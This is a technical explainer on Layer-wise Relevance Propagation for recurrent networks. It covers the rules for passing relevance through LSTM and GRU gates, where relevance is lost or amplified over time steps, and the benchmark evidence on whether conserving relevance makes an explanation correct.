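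Detaching the gate gives the same result as the rule, because it treats the gate as a constant in the backward pass, like a weight. The product is then linear in the signal, so Gradient × Input assigns g·s to the signal and zero to the gate.

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* adds a mathematical argument from deep Taylor decomposition. This framework treats a neuron's relevance as a function of the values below it and approximates that function linearly, starting from a root, a nearby point where the relevance is zero. Starting from zero means that the linear terms have the whole relevance to account for. Let a be the weighted sum behind the gate and b the weighted sum behind the signal, so that the gate is σ(a) and the signal is tanh(b). The argument has four steps:

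1. Model the relevance of the product as c·σ(a)·tanh(b), with the constant c chosen to match the actual relevance.
2. Find the nearest root. The sigmoid never reaches zero, and tanh(b) is zero only when b = 0. The nearest root therefore has b = 0 and leaves a unchanged.
3. Calculate the gate's term, which is the slope in the direction of a, multiplied by the change in a. There is no change in a, so the gate receives nothing.
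4. Calculate the signal's term in the same way. The slope of tanh at zero is 1, so this term is c·σ(a)·b.

The signal's term is larger than the relevance that LRP has to distribute, c·σ(a)·tanh(b), by a factor of b/tanh(b), because tanh levels off for large inputs while the linear approximation keeps rising. For a signal of −0.5, b is about −0.55, and the approximation gives the signal 1.10 units for every unit available. For a signal of −0.96, b is about −1.95, and the signal gets 2.03 units. The signal-take-all rule discards this excess and passes on exactly one unit. The Taylor argument therefore explains which factor should receive the relevance, but the amount must be set by conservation.

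Arras and colleagues note that the mismatch vanishes if the LSTM uses the identity function or a ReLU in place of tanh. The identity function is linear, so the linear approximation is exact. A ReLU is also linear for positive b, and for negative b the product is zero, so there is no relevance to divide. But if the signal uses a sigmoid, gate and signal have the same form and neither can reach zero. Arras and colleagues say such cells need a different rule.

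The root plays much the same role as the baseline in Integrated Gradients. If the baseline sets the signal to zero and keeps the gate at its current value, Integrated Gradients assigns the whole product to the signal, as the signal-take-all rule does. If the baseline sets both to zero, each factor receives half, as in the equal-split rule, because the two grow together along the path. The equal-split rule therefore has a reasonable justification too, and researchers have since returned to it for Mamba, a newer type of sequence model.

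### When the gate carries information

Taking the gate as given is a problem when an input affects the prediction by changing the gate. Suppose word A opens a gate from 0.1 to 0.9, word B produces a signal of 1, and the output is their product, 0.9. Without word A the output would be 0.1, and without word B it would be 0. Signal-take-all and equal-split both conserve relevance here, but signal-take-all gives all 0.9 to word B and nothing to word A, despite word A's large effect on the output. Equal-split sends 0.45 towards each word, though the gate's bias may absorb some of word A's share.

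The forward-pass argument doesn't resolve this. It shows that the relevance of word B reflects how far the gate was open, but word A opened the gate.

Arras and colleagues found signs of this in LSTMs that they trained to add or subtract two numbers in a sequence. Signal-take-all worked well with one memory cell, but its results got worse with more cells. They suggest that the larger networks might also store the numbers in their gates. They add that this can happen in the addition task when all the numbers are positive, perhaps because a gate's value is always positive too. They also describe a simple game in which an early event influences the predicted reward only through the input gate, and so receives no relevance under signal-take-all.

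An appendix to *RUDDER* describes an LSTM redesigned for LRP. The forget gate is always 1, and the input and output gates read only the outputs of memory cells, never the current input. The current input can then enter the memory only through the signal. The derivation treats the input gate "like a weight", which amounts to signal-take-all, and the relevance of time step t is:

R(zₜ) = iₜ·zₜ / (i₁·z₁ + … + i_T·z_T) · R(y_T)

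This redesign solves only part of the problem. According to the appendix, using the gates without giving them relevance "may lead to inconsistencies". The memory cells that control the gates depend on earlier inputs, so an earlier event can influence the output through a gate without receiving relevance for it. *RUDDER* also describes a cell with no gates, whose memory is a plain sum of signals. This removes the products entirely, but one input can no longer determine whether the cell stores another.

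Giving relevance to a gate can leave its inputs with very large shares of opposite sign. The epsilon rule divides the gate's relevance among the terms of its weighted sum, which is close to zero when the gate is half open. Suppose the terms are 1.00 and −0.99, so the sum is 0.01, and the gate has a relevance of 0.5. Without a stabiliser, the two inputs receive 50 and −49.5. These shares add up to 0.5, as conservation requires, but they are useless as an explanation. Signal-take-all avoids this problem because it gives gates no relevance, which may help explain why it performed best of the four rules in Arras and colleagues' tests on standard LSTMs.

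### The gated recurrent unit

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler alternative to the LSTM, with two gates and no separate memory cell. It first computes a candidate state n from the current input and the previous state h, then mixes the candidate with the previous state:

- nₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U(rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁) + b)
- hₜ = uₜ ⊙ nₜ + (1 − uₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁

The reset gate r controls how much of the previous state helps to form the candidate. The update gate u controls how the previous state and the candidate are mixed, so the factor 1 − u acts as an LSTM's forget gate. (Some papers swap the roles of u and 1 − u.) Arras and colleagues treat the whole factor 1 − u as a gate. Under signal-take-all, the update gate therefore receives no relevance from either of its two products, and the reset gate receives none from its single product.

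If the update gate is 0.75, the candidate is 0.8 and the previous state is 0.4, the new state is 0.75·0.8 + 0.25·0.4 = 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. If its relevance is also 0.7, signal-take-all gives 0.6 to the candidate and 0.1 to the previous state. The candidate then passes its relevance back to the current input and the previous state. If each supplied half of the candidate's weighted sum, each receives 0.3. As in the LSTM, the previous state receives relevance by two routes, here 0.1 directly and 0.3 through the candidate, for a total of 0.4.

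A rule that gives gates a share must also decide how to pass relevance back through 1 − u. One option is to treat it as a sum of the constant 1 and −u, and apply the epsilon rule. Another uses the identity 1 − σ(a) = σ(−a), which makes 1 − u a second sigmoid with the same inputs as u. Under equal-split, the two options give different results:

| | Candidate | Previous state | Update gate | Constant 1 | Total |
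|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Equal-split, 1 − u as a sum | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Equal-split, 1 − u as a sigmoid | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.7 |

Neither option is entirely satisfactory. If the candidate and the previous state are both 0.8, the new state is 0.8 whatever the value of the update gate, so the gate has no effect. The sigmoid version still gives the gate half the relevance. The version with a sum correctly gives the gate zero, but assigns that half to the constant 1, so it does not reach the input. Signal-take-all divides the full 0.8 between the candidate and the previous state in the same proportions as the gate mixed them.

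## Where is relevance lost or amplified on its way back through time?

Even when the product rule conserves relevance, biases, stabilisers and the network's initial state can each absorb some of the output score, so the words of a sentence may not receive all of it. Contributions that cancel make individual relevances very large without changing their total. Both effects may be small in a ten-layer feed-forward network, but they can recur at hundreds of time steps in an unrolled recurrent network.

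### Relevance held by biases

Suppose two inputs contribute 2 and 1 to a neuron, its bias adds 1, and the neuron has a relevance of 4. With no stabiliser, the epsilon rule gives the inputs 2 and 1, and the remaining 1 goes to the bias. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues treat the bias as an extra neuron whose value is always 1. This extra neuron has no inputs, so its relevance stops there.

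In their 2017 study of sentiment analysis, Arras and colleagues also defined a variant that returns this share to the inputs. For a neuron k with N inputs and bias b(k), the message to input j is:

R(j←k) = [z(jk) + (ε·sign(z(k)) + δ·b(k)) / N] / [z(k) + ε·sign(z(k))] · R(k)

With δ = 1, the inputs split the bias's share equally and the total stays exactly the same. In the example, the inputs get 2.5 and 1.5. With δ = 0, the default in that study, the bias keeps its share. Unlike the plain epsilon rule, this formula returns the stabiliser's share to the inputs in both cases. Bach and colleagues had already spread the bias equally for some kernel classifiers, giving each of the V input dimensions b/V.

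The equal split is arbitrary, because nothing in the forward pass ties the bias to particular inputs. Another option is to ignore biases in the backward pass, so that the two inputs divide the 4 in the ratio 2 to 1. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) does this for one of its rules on image networks.

| Treatment of the bias | Input 1 | Input 2 | Bias | Total |
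|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias keeps its share | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Equal spreading | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 4 |
| Bias ignored | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0 | 4 |

Equal spreading gives relevance even to an input whose value is zero. It also sends relevance back to earlier time steps. In the sentiment network, each cell input receives 60 numbers from the current word and 60 from the previous output, so the formula sends half of the bias's share to each, regardless of how much they contributed. At the first step, the previous output is all zeros, so the half sent there reaches no word.

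The bias's share can build up over a sequence. The memory cell in the earlier example stores 0.8, −0.2 and 0.6, with a forget gate of 0.5 and an output of 1.4. If the signal is linear and the bias contributes 0.2 to each stored value, the words contribute 0.6, −0.4 and 0.4.

| Relevance of | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Bias | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
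| Stored value | 0.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Half the score, 0.7, is assigned to the bias. The cell would also output 0.7 if all three words contributed nothing, so here the bias's relevance equals the score for an empty input. Spreading that relevance over the words would credit them with part of the score that the network produces without them. In a trained LSTM, the gates change with the words, so the bias's relevance need not exactly match the score for an empty input.

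A bias can also have negative relevance. If the bias in the first example were −1, the neuron's sum would be 2. If its relevance were also 2, the inputs would still receive 2 and 1, a total of 3, which is 1 more than the neuron's relevance. An excess at one time step can hide a shortfall at another.

### Stabilisers and cancelling contributions

Suppose a neuron has contributions of 5 and −4.9 and a relevance of 1. The contributions add up to 0.1, so their shares of the relevance are 50 and −49. A stabiliser of 0.1 doubles the denominator and reduces the shares to 25 and −24.5. These add up to 0.5, so half the relevance is lost, but the larger share is still 25 times what the neuron received. In tanh and ReLU neurons, shares this large arise mainly where large weights later in the network magnify a small activation.

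For a neuron without a bias, the epsilon rule passes on a fraction |z| / (|z| + ε) of the relevance, where z is the neuron's sum and ε is the stabiliser. The loss depends on the size of ε relative to z, and researchers choose very different values for ε. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) sets it to 0.001, while *Saliency Maps Generation for Automatic Text Summarization* (2019) uses 0.00001 for an LSTM that summarises text. When |z| is 0.1, the larger value absorbs about 1% of the relevance and the smaller one about 0.01%.

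*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) interprets this loss by describing the backward pass as a game in which players move from neuron to neuron towards the input. At each neuron, a player can move to one of the neuron's inputs, move to its bias or stop, and a larger stabiliser makes stopping more likely. Neurons with weak evidence therefore lose much of their relevance, while those with strong evidence lose hardly any. The proof covers LRP rules that treat positive and negative contributions separately, and the experiments use image networks, so neither covers the epsilon rule on a recurrent network. But the game suggests why long sequences are vulnerable to this loss, since each time step gives players another chance to stop.

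### Growth without any loss

Relevance can also grow on its way back even when the total is conserved. Suppose a memory cell with a forget gate of 1 stores 8, −4, −2 and −1 at four successive steps, so that its final memory is 1, and suppose the relevance of that memory is also 1. Each step then receives relevance equal to the value it stored. The relevance passed back through the memory doubles at each step, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, and the negative relevance of the later steps offsets this growth.

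These large numbers are accurate, because the first step did put 8 into the memory and later steps took out 7. They still make the explanation fragile, since a small error in a large term can exceed the score. Arras and colleagues avoid the problem in their redesigned LSTM by using a sigmoid for the signal, which makes every stored value positive. With the forget gate fixed at 1, the memory never decreases and its contributions cannot cancel. The redesign also adds a negative bias to the signal to stop the memory from drifting upwards at every step.

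Some propagation rules themselves amplify positive and negative relevance. The β rule multiplies the shares of the positive contributions by 1 + β and those of the negative contributions by −β, so each neuron's messages still add up to its relevance. With β = 1, one unit of relevance becomes 2 and −1. If no opposing messages cancel, the positive and negative totals are 5 and −4 one layer further back, then 14 and −13. After ten layers they are 29,525 and −29,524, which still add up to 1.

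Binder and colleagues prove that after t layers, the positive relevances add up to at most 2^(t−1)·(1+β)^t, whatever the network's weights. With β = 0 there is no negative relevance, and the sum stays between 0 and 1. They prove no such limit for the epsilon rule, whose denominator can come arbitrarily close to zero.

They also tested LRP on three image networks, none of them recurrent, with 1,000 photographs. For each photograph, they averaged the explanations of one set of altered copies and compared the result with the average for another set. On ResNet-50, with 25 noisy copies per set, the reported ratios imply that the typical distance between averages was about six times as large for β = 1 as for β = 0. After they rescaled the averages to the same length, the distance was still about twice as large. Negative relevance therefore made the explanations less stable, but setting β to 0 leaves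 all evidence against a prediction out of the explanation.

*Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) analyses LRP as a product of matrices, one for each layer. A matrix's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and the product of the norms limits how much the explanation can grow. An unrolled recurrent network adds at least one matrix per time step. If each had a norm of 1.05, the limit after 100 steps would be more than 130-fold growth. The paper analyses the γ rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions, and cites earlier findings that small values of γ give noisy explanations. At γ = 0, this rule becomes the epsilon rule without a stabiliser, so those findings are relevant to recurrent networks, although the paper is not about them.

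### Relevance left in the initial state

The backward pass ends at the state the network held before the first input. A state of zero receives no relevance, but some networks learn their initial state or carry it over from an earlier piece of text. The more memory the network retains between steps, the more relevance a nonzero initial state can receive. If the three-step cell above started with a memory of 0.8, its output would be 1.6, of which 0.2 would belong to the initial state. With a forget gate of 1, the output would be 4, of which 1.6 would belong to the initial state.

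In *Fact or Artifact?*, Landt-Hayen, Claus and colleagues (2023) fed artificial images of 100 columns into an echo state network, one column per time step, and used LRP to measure how much relevance remained at the first step. An echo state network is a recurrent network with random, fixed internal weights, in which only the output layer is trained. Its leak rate, α, determines how much of the state each new input replaces, so 1 − α acts like a forget gate.

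| Leak rate | Relevance remaining at the first step |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90.7% |
| 0.005 | 63.1% |
| 0.01 | 41.9% |
| 0.05 | 2.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.0% |

All the remainder went to the first column, which Landt-Hayen and colleagues considered unreasonable. They added a dummy column of ones at the start of every image to absorb the remainder and left that column out of the displayed maps. This removes the distortion, but at their preferred leak rate of 0.005 it also hides well over half of the score.

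The size of the remainder may reflect their LRP procedure more than the network. The percentages closely follow (1 − α)⁹⁹, the fraction of the first state that remains at the end. But at a leak rate of 0.001, each column adds a similar small amount to the state, so dividing relevance in proportion to contributions should give each column about 1%.

They also found relevance concentrated in the wrong places within a time step. When they applied the method to maps of sea surface temperature, the highest relevance fell between South Africa and Antarctica. Columns there contain little ocean, so a few valid points received the column's whole relevance. The effect disappeared when they shuffled the valid points and fed them in as equal-sized pieces.

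### Losses that resemble forgetting

Small losses of relevance compound over time steps. Suppose each step back absorbs 2% of the relevance that crosses it. Then 82% remains after 10 steps, 36% after 50, and about 13% after 100. A stabiliser of 0.001 causes exactly this 2% loss per step when the memory's value stays at 0.049. If negative biases instead added 2% at every step, relevance would grow about sevenfold over 100 steps.

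The network's design determines which losses compound. A plain recurrent network adds its bias to the same sum as its previous state, so LRP assigns the bias a share of the relevance at every step back. An LSTM's memory update has no bias, so relevance that stays in the memory can lose only what the stabiliser absorbs. When relevance leaves the memory through the signal, LRP assigns a share to the signal's bias. Some of the rest returns to the memory through the previous output and can lose another share to the bias further back.

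Leakage and the fading caused by forget gates both make early inputs look unimportant. Forgetting reduces what an early input contributed to the score, while leakage leaves part of the score unexplained. In the echo state networks, a leak rate of 0.2 moved all the relevance to the last columns. Accuracy also fell to chance, because the feature that distinguished the classes was on the left and the network had forgotten it. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Echo State Networks applied to Earth System Variability* (2022), an earlier study by the same group, reports the same combination of late relevance and declining performance on real temperature maps.

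Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied a related effect in LSTMs. They measured saliency, the absolute value of the output's derivative with respect to each input, and did not test LRP. They generated 100-step series of random noise and added or subtracted a block of ones, depending on the class. Only the block differed between classes, so a good saliency map should highlight it. They scored the overlap between the map and the input from 0 to 1.

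| Steps containing the block | LSTM accuracy | LSTM overlap | Overlap with input-cell attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 0.103 |
| 30–70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 0.124 |
| 70–100 | 100% | 0.019 | 0.110 |

Input-cell attention, their modification of the LSTM that lets each time step read directly from all earlier inputs, reached 100% accuracy in all three cases. The ordinary LSTM was close to guessing when the block came early, so there was little use of the block for saliency to detect. With the block in the middle, the LSTM must have used it, so the overlap of zero points to a failure of the explanation. However, the overlap score also depends on the size of the derivatives, so a map of very small values would score near zero even if it highlighted the right steps.

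Ismail and colleagues chose saliency to represent more complex methods, citing the modified-gradient proof by Ancona and colleagues, but that proof doesn't cover gated products. Saliency and LRP both shrink with the forget gates, but saliency also shrinks with the slope of tanh, while LRP passes relevance through tanh unchanged. The experiment therefore doesn't show that LRP would have missed the middle block.

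*Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) repeated the experiment with a training procedure designed to produce clearer saliency maps. An LSTM trained in the usual way again favoured late steps, but one trained with the new procedure did not. This study also measured saliency rather than LRP. Since only the training differed, explaining an LSTM does not always produce a preference for late steps.

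### Auditing an explanation

A conservation audit checks where the score went. Hao gives the basic equation for an LSTM, in which the output score equals the relevance of all inputs plus the relevance of all biases. Adding the other places where relevance can end gives:

output score = inputs + biases + stabilisers + initial state

The audit first compares the sum of the input relevances with the output score. If they differ, the other three terms should account for the gap, apart from rounding error. Any remaining gap suggests a mistake in the backward pass, such as a missing connection to the previous output.

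The next step is to record the total at every time cut. For the three-step cell with a bias of 0.2, the record is:

| Time cut | Crossing the cut | Later words | Later biases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After step 3 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Between steps 2 and 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Between steps 1 and 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Before step 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

Without the column for biases, the total would fall from 1.4 to 1.0, then 0.8 and 0.7. A gradual change like this suggests that many steps each absorb a little relevance, while a sudden jump suggests a denominator close to zero at one step. Recording the sum of absolute relevances also helps, because large positive and negative values can cancel in the ordinary total. Repeating the calculation with a smaller stabiliser shows whether the scores depend on its size.

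The absorbed share should appear next to the word scores. Here it is 0.7 out of 1.4, or 50%. Biases, stabilisers and the initial state should have separate figures, since a positive amount in one can offset a negative amount in another. Rescaling the word scores to sum to the output would hide these amounts, and it would not restore the balance between early and late words if the early ones had lost more relevance.

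In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras and colleagues similarly compared the output with the relevance of the two steps that contained the numbers, for 50 small LSTMs trained to add two numbers and 50 trained to subtract them. Under the signal-take-all rule, the average squared difference was 0.000002 for addition and 0.0008 for subtraction. This difference includes both relevance given to the wrong steps and relevance absorbed, so both must have been small. But there were few ways for relevance to leak, because the networks had one memory cell and no output bias, the test sequences were only 13 or 14 steps long, and LRP needed no stabiliser.

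## Does conserving relevance make an explanation correct?

Global conservation is a single equation that fixes the sum of the relevances, so for a sequence of T words, T − 1 relevances remain free. The three-step memory cell with a forget gate of 0.5 had an output of 1.4, which LRP divided into 0.4, −0.2 and 1.2. Relevances of 1.2, −0.2 and 0.4 have the same sum, but the largest is wrongly assigned to the first step. Replacing the third stored value with zero lowers the output by 1.2, while replacing the first lowers it by only 0.4.

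Local conservation adds an equation for every neuron, but a neuron with n inputs still has n − 1 free choices. Suppose a rule sent all of each neuron's relevance to the first input on its list. It would balance at every neuron and every time cut, for any network, including one with random weights. The rule that Xiong and colleagues use for LSTM cells shows where the real content of an explanation lies. They compute a raw score T(jk) for each connection from j to k, then divide it by the sum of the scores:

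R(j | k) = T(jk) / Σⱼ′ T(j′k)

Dividing the raw scores by their sum makes the shares add up to 1 whatever the scores are, provided the sum isn't zero. So whether the explanation is correct depends only on the raw scores.

An explanation can be useful without conserving relevance. For example, halving every relevance in a correct explanation breaks conservation but keeps the order and the signs. Researchers have to test correctness by comparing the explanation with a known answer or with the network's behaviour on changed inputs. The main such tests for LRP on LSTMs date from 2017 to 2019.

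### Adding and subtracting two numbers

In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras and colleagues built a task whose correct explanation is known. Each step of a sequence holds a pair of numbers, one of which is zero. At two random steps, the first number is nonzero, and the network has to add these two numbers or subtract the later one from the earlier. At every other step, the second number is nonzero and doesn't affect the answer. If the numbers to add or subtract are 0.9 and 0.6, in that order, their relevances should be 0.9 and 0.6 for addition and 0.9 and −0.6 for subtraction, with zero relevance everywhere else.

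The networks are the one-cell LSTMs from the earlier conservation check, 50 for each task, each with only 17 parameters. Arras and colleagues trained them on sequences of 4 to 10 steps and explained 2,500 test sequences of 13 or 14 steps. The table gives averages over the 50 networks, in percent. The first two figures for each task are correlations between a number and the relevance of its step. The third is the share of all absolute relevance that fell on the two steps that mattered.

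| Method | Add: first | Add: second | Add: share | Subtract: first | Subtract: second | Subtract: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | −100 | 100 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 99.995 | 99.995 | 99.95 | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
| LRP, equal-split | 29.0 | 51.5 | 54.1 | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 |
| LRP, absolute-value | 7.0 | 12.4 | 18.0 | 1.2 | −23.0 | 15.1 |
| LRP, proportional | 0.8 | 10.1 | 18.1 | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15.0 |
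| Gradient × Input | 99.96 | 99.95 | 99.7 | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
| Occlusion | 99.99 | 99.99 | 99.8 | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |
| Contextual decomposition | 99.997 | 99.997 | 99.9 | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |

The four LRP rules ran without a stabiliser, so they all conserve relevance except for the share assigned to the biases, but only signal-take-all identified the right steps. On subtraction, the proportional and absolute-value rules did no better than an explanation that spreads relevance evenly over the 13 or 14 steps, which would put about 15% on the two that matter.

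The proportional rule got the amounts of relevance wrong as well as the locations. On the addition task, the average squared difference between the output and the summed relevance of the two steps was close to zero for signal-take-all but 1.3 for the proportional rule. Given how Arras and colleagues drew the numbers, assigning no relevance to those steps would have given an error of about 1.17.

Occlusion and contextual decomposition are alternatives to LRP that don't use a backward pass. Occlusion sets the input at one step to zero and takes the drop in the output as that step's relevance. Contextual decomposition runs the LSTM forwards and splits every quantity into a part due to a chosen word or phrase and a part due to everything else. To keep the parts separate through tanh and the sigmoid, it replaces those functions with linear approximations. The two parts add up to the network's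 final state, and the relevance of the word or phrase is the effect of its part on the output. Both methods need a separate run for every step of the sequence, whereas LRP needs one forward and one backward pass.

Both were almost perfect on addition and failed on subtraction. A network can add the two numbers without tracking their order, by summing the first number of every pair. Subtraction depends on the order, since 0.9 followed by 0.6 gives 0.3 and 0.6 followed by 0.9 gives −0.3. The LSTM uses the same weights at every step, so it can give the second number a minus sign only if its state records that another number has already arrived. An explanation of subtraction therefore has to handle the recurrent connections and the gates correctly.

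Arras and colleagues suspect that occlusion failed because the training sequences always contained two relevant numbers, and removing one made the networks' output unreliable. Zeroing the input at any other step also creates an input that never occurred in training, a pair of zeros, and this may be why occlusion put three quarters of its relevance on steps that had no effect on the answer. For contextual decomposition, they blame gates close to 0 or 1, where a linear approximation of the sigmoid is poor.

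Gradient × Input passed both tests although it counts products twice. The task's design probably helped. A network that has learned to compute the first number minus the second has slopes of about 1 and −1, so multiplying slope by input returns the right answer, however many gates the signal crossed. The method would not have this advantage on a strongly nonlinear task.

Arras and colleagues call the test necessary but not sufficient, and even signal-take-all did worse when they gave the networks more memory cells. A method that fails on a network with 17 parameters is hard to trust on a larger one, but passing the test doesn't guarantee that it will work there.

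### Deleting words

Nobody knows the correct relevances for real sentences, so researchers often test an explanation by deleting the words it ranks highest and measuring how much the prediction worsens. Arras and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the five-class film-review network from their 2017 study, which classified 46.3% of sentences correctly. They used the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words and removed up to three words from each. If the network had classified a sentence correctly, they removed the words with the highest relevance for the true class, expecting accuracy to fall. If it had misclassified the sentence, they removed the words with the lowest relevance, expecting accuracy to rise.

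The results are on a scale where removing random words scores 0 and one version of occlusion scores 100. That version measures how much the probability of the true class drops when a word is set to zero. It is the upper reference because it closely resembles the test.

| Method | Removing the most relevant words | Removing the least relevant words |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, drop in probability | 100 | 100 |
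| LRP, signal-take-all | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion, drop in score | 96 | 50 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient × Input | 66 | 31 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| LRP, proportional | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, absolute-value | −1 | −1 |
| LRP, equal-split | −3 | 3 |

Signal-take-all again did far better than the other conserving rules, two of which were no better than chance. It also clearly beat Gradient × Input, which had matched it on arithmetic. The squared gradient did worse than chance on misclassified sentences because it has no negative values. Its lowest scores therefore go to words that hardly matter, such as "of", rather than to words that count against the class.

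The earlier study, *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, tests conservation more directly by comparing its default rule with a variant that spreads the bias's share equally over the inputs. The strictly conserving variant did slightly worse, and Arras and colleagues recommended the default, which does not fully conserve relevance. This result fits the objection that equal spreading is arbitrary.

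Deletion tests depend only on how the words rank by relevance. Multiplying every relevance by ten would not change the result, so the tests may not detect a failure to conserve relevance. They can also miss the contributions of words that duplicate each other. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "excellent", deleting either word may change nothing, although both contributed to the score.

A more basic problem is that a network may behave strangely on a sentence with missing words. Poerner and colleagues object that deletion breaks syntax, which may introduce artefacts. Arras and colleagues got similar results when they set words to zero instead of removing them, but a sentence with zeros in it is also unusual. Occlusion was wrong on the subtraction task, yet a deletion test would probably have favoured it, since both measure the same reaction to an unfamiliar input. A score of 97 therefore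 shows that a method's results closely match occlusion's on which words matter when they are missing.

Even so, researchers still use such tests to choose between propagation rules. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) applies LRP to models of gene activity, none of them recurrent, and selects the combination of rules for each architecture by perturbing the inputs that each combination ranks highest. It ranks genes on one set of cells and masks them in another, which reduces the risk of choosing a rule that suits only the test cells. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which tries LRP on a small chaotic weather model, also calls the rule for each layer a design choice that needs justification. Both studies had to choose between rules because conservation alone does not identify the right explanation.

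Other checks test whether an explanation is reproducible. Conservation does not guarantee this, because two explanations can each add up to the score exactly and still assign different relevance to every time step. *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (2026) examines networks, including LSTMs, that predict how long an engine will keep working. Besides deleting the highest-ranked measurements, it inserts them into an empty input, adds slight noise to see whether the explanation changes, and compares explanations of two LSTMs trained from different random starting points. The study applies these checks to methods such as Integrated Gradients and occlusion, but they would suit LRP equally well.

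### Text with a known source or subject

Another option is to ask people which words matter. Arras and colleagues looked at pairs such as "not good" that their network classified as negative. For the negative class, the negation had an average relevance of 2.5 and the positive word −1.4. Most readers would find this convincing, but what a reader finds convincing may differ from what the network used. In an example from Poerner and colleagues, the surname Kolstad appears 13 times in a collection of newsgroup posts, 11 of them in posts about electronics. A network can learn to treat the name as a sign of electronics, and an explanation that highlights it is then correct, even though a human annotator would not mark it.

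Their own tests use text where the position of the evidence is known without human judgement. For the hybrid-document test, they shuffled sentences from different documents, joined them ten at a time and had a network classify the result. An explanation scores a hit if its most relevant word comes from a document that belongs to the predicted class. For the agreement test, a network reads the beginning of a sentence and predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above [encourages]", the most relevant word should be the subject, "link", not the nearer noun, "editor".

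The table gives the percentage of hits for the LSTMs. LRP used the signal-take-all rule throughout. The last column covers correct predictions only.

| Method | Yelp reviews | Newsgroup posts | Words marked by people | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 91 | 79 | 74 | 86 |
| DeepLIFT | 94 | 78 | 70 | 85 |
| Gradient × Input | 81 | 59 | 14 | 73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 85 | 60 | 21 | 78 |
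| Occlusion of one word | 74 | 60 | 19 | 86 |
| Substring sampling | 93 | 83 | 76 | 67 |
| Random word | 70 | 22 | 6 | 27 |

The Yelp test is easy because it has only two classes, so a random word scores 70%. The newsgroup posts, with 20 topics, separate the methods much more clearly. LRP and DeepLIFT were the most consistent across tests and architectures. Substring sampling, which Poerner and colleagues developed, feeds the network random pieces of the text, up to six words long, and fits a linear model to its outputs. It did best in most of the hybrid-document comparisons but badly on agreement, where the subject and verb can be too far apart to fit in one piece. Always choosing the word before the verb would have scored 66% on that test.

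The agreement test also covers wrong predictions. If the network wrongly predicts a plural verb, a good explanation should point to a plural noun that could have caused the error. LRP often did this for the LSTM. On about 20,000 sentences with wrong predictions, the word with the highest LRP relevance was a noun that matched the predicted verb in number 52% of the time, compared with 12% for a randomly chosen word.

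Poerner and colleagues also tested Murdoch and Szlam's forward decomposition, which follows each step's contribution through the forget gates. On the LSTM it was about as good as LRP, scoring 92% on Yelp and 86% on subjects. On GRUs it did worse, scoring 79% on Yelp against 92% for LRP. They advise against it because it follows information only through the additive memory and misses the other ways earlier steps affect later ones.

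The known answers are imperfect. A positive review can contain a negative sentence, and in "few if any events in history [are]", the word "few" is a reasonable sign of a plural even though it isn't the subject. Poerner and colleagues therefore trust the comparison between methods more than the absolute figures. Both tests also check only the most relevant word. An explanation could rank the right word first, divide the rest of the score badly, and still count as a hit.

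### An impossibility theorem for scores that add up

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, raise a more general objection. They ask whether a user can tell from a feature's attribution how the model would respond if that feature changed. Their main theorem has four premises:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output over a baseline distribution, for every model, baseline and input.
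- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.
- A distant baseline: some of the baseline distribution lies outside the range of feature values that the user is asking about.
- A rich class of models: whatever behaviour the user wants to detect near x, the class contains models that behave that way there and are piecewise linear elsewhere.

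Under these premises, no test based only on the attributions can guarantee better results than random guessing. For a test of whether the output rises with a feature, sensitivity is the probability of detecting a rise when there is one, and specificity is the probability of correctly reporting no rise. By the theorem, specificity is at most 1 − sensitivity when both are measured on the worst-case models, and a coin toss already reaches this limit.

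Conserving relevance does not make an explanation correct. For example, consider two networks that each take a single input x. Network A computes ReLU(x), and network B computes 4·ReLU(x) − 6·ReLU(x − 0.5). Both output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, but at x = 1 a small increase in x raises the output of A and lowers the output of B.

| Network | Slope at x = 1 | Complete method, baseline 0 | Epsilon rule, bias keeps its share | Bias's share returned to the input |
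|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | −2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

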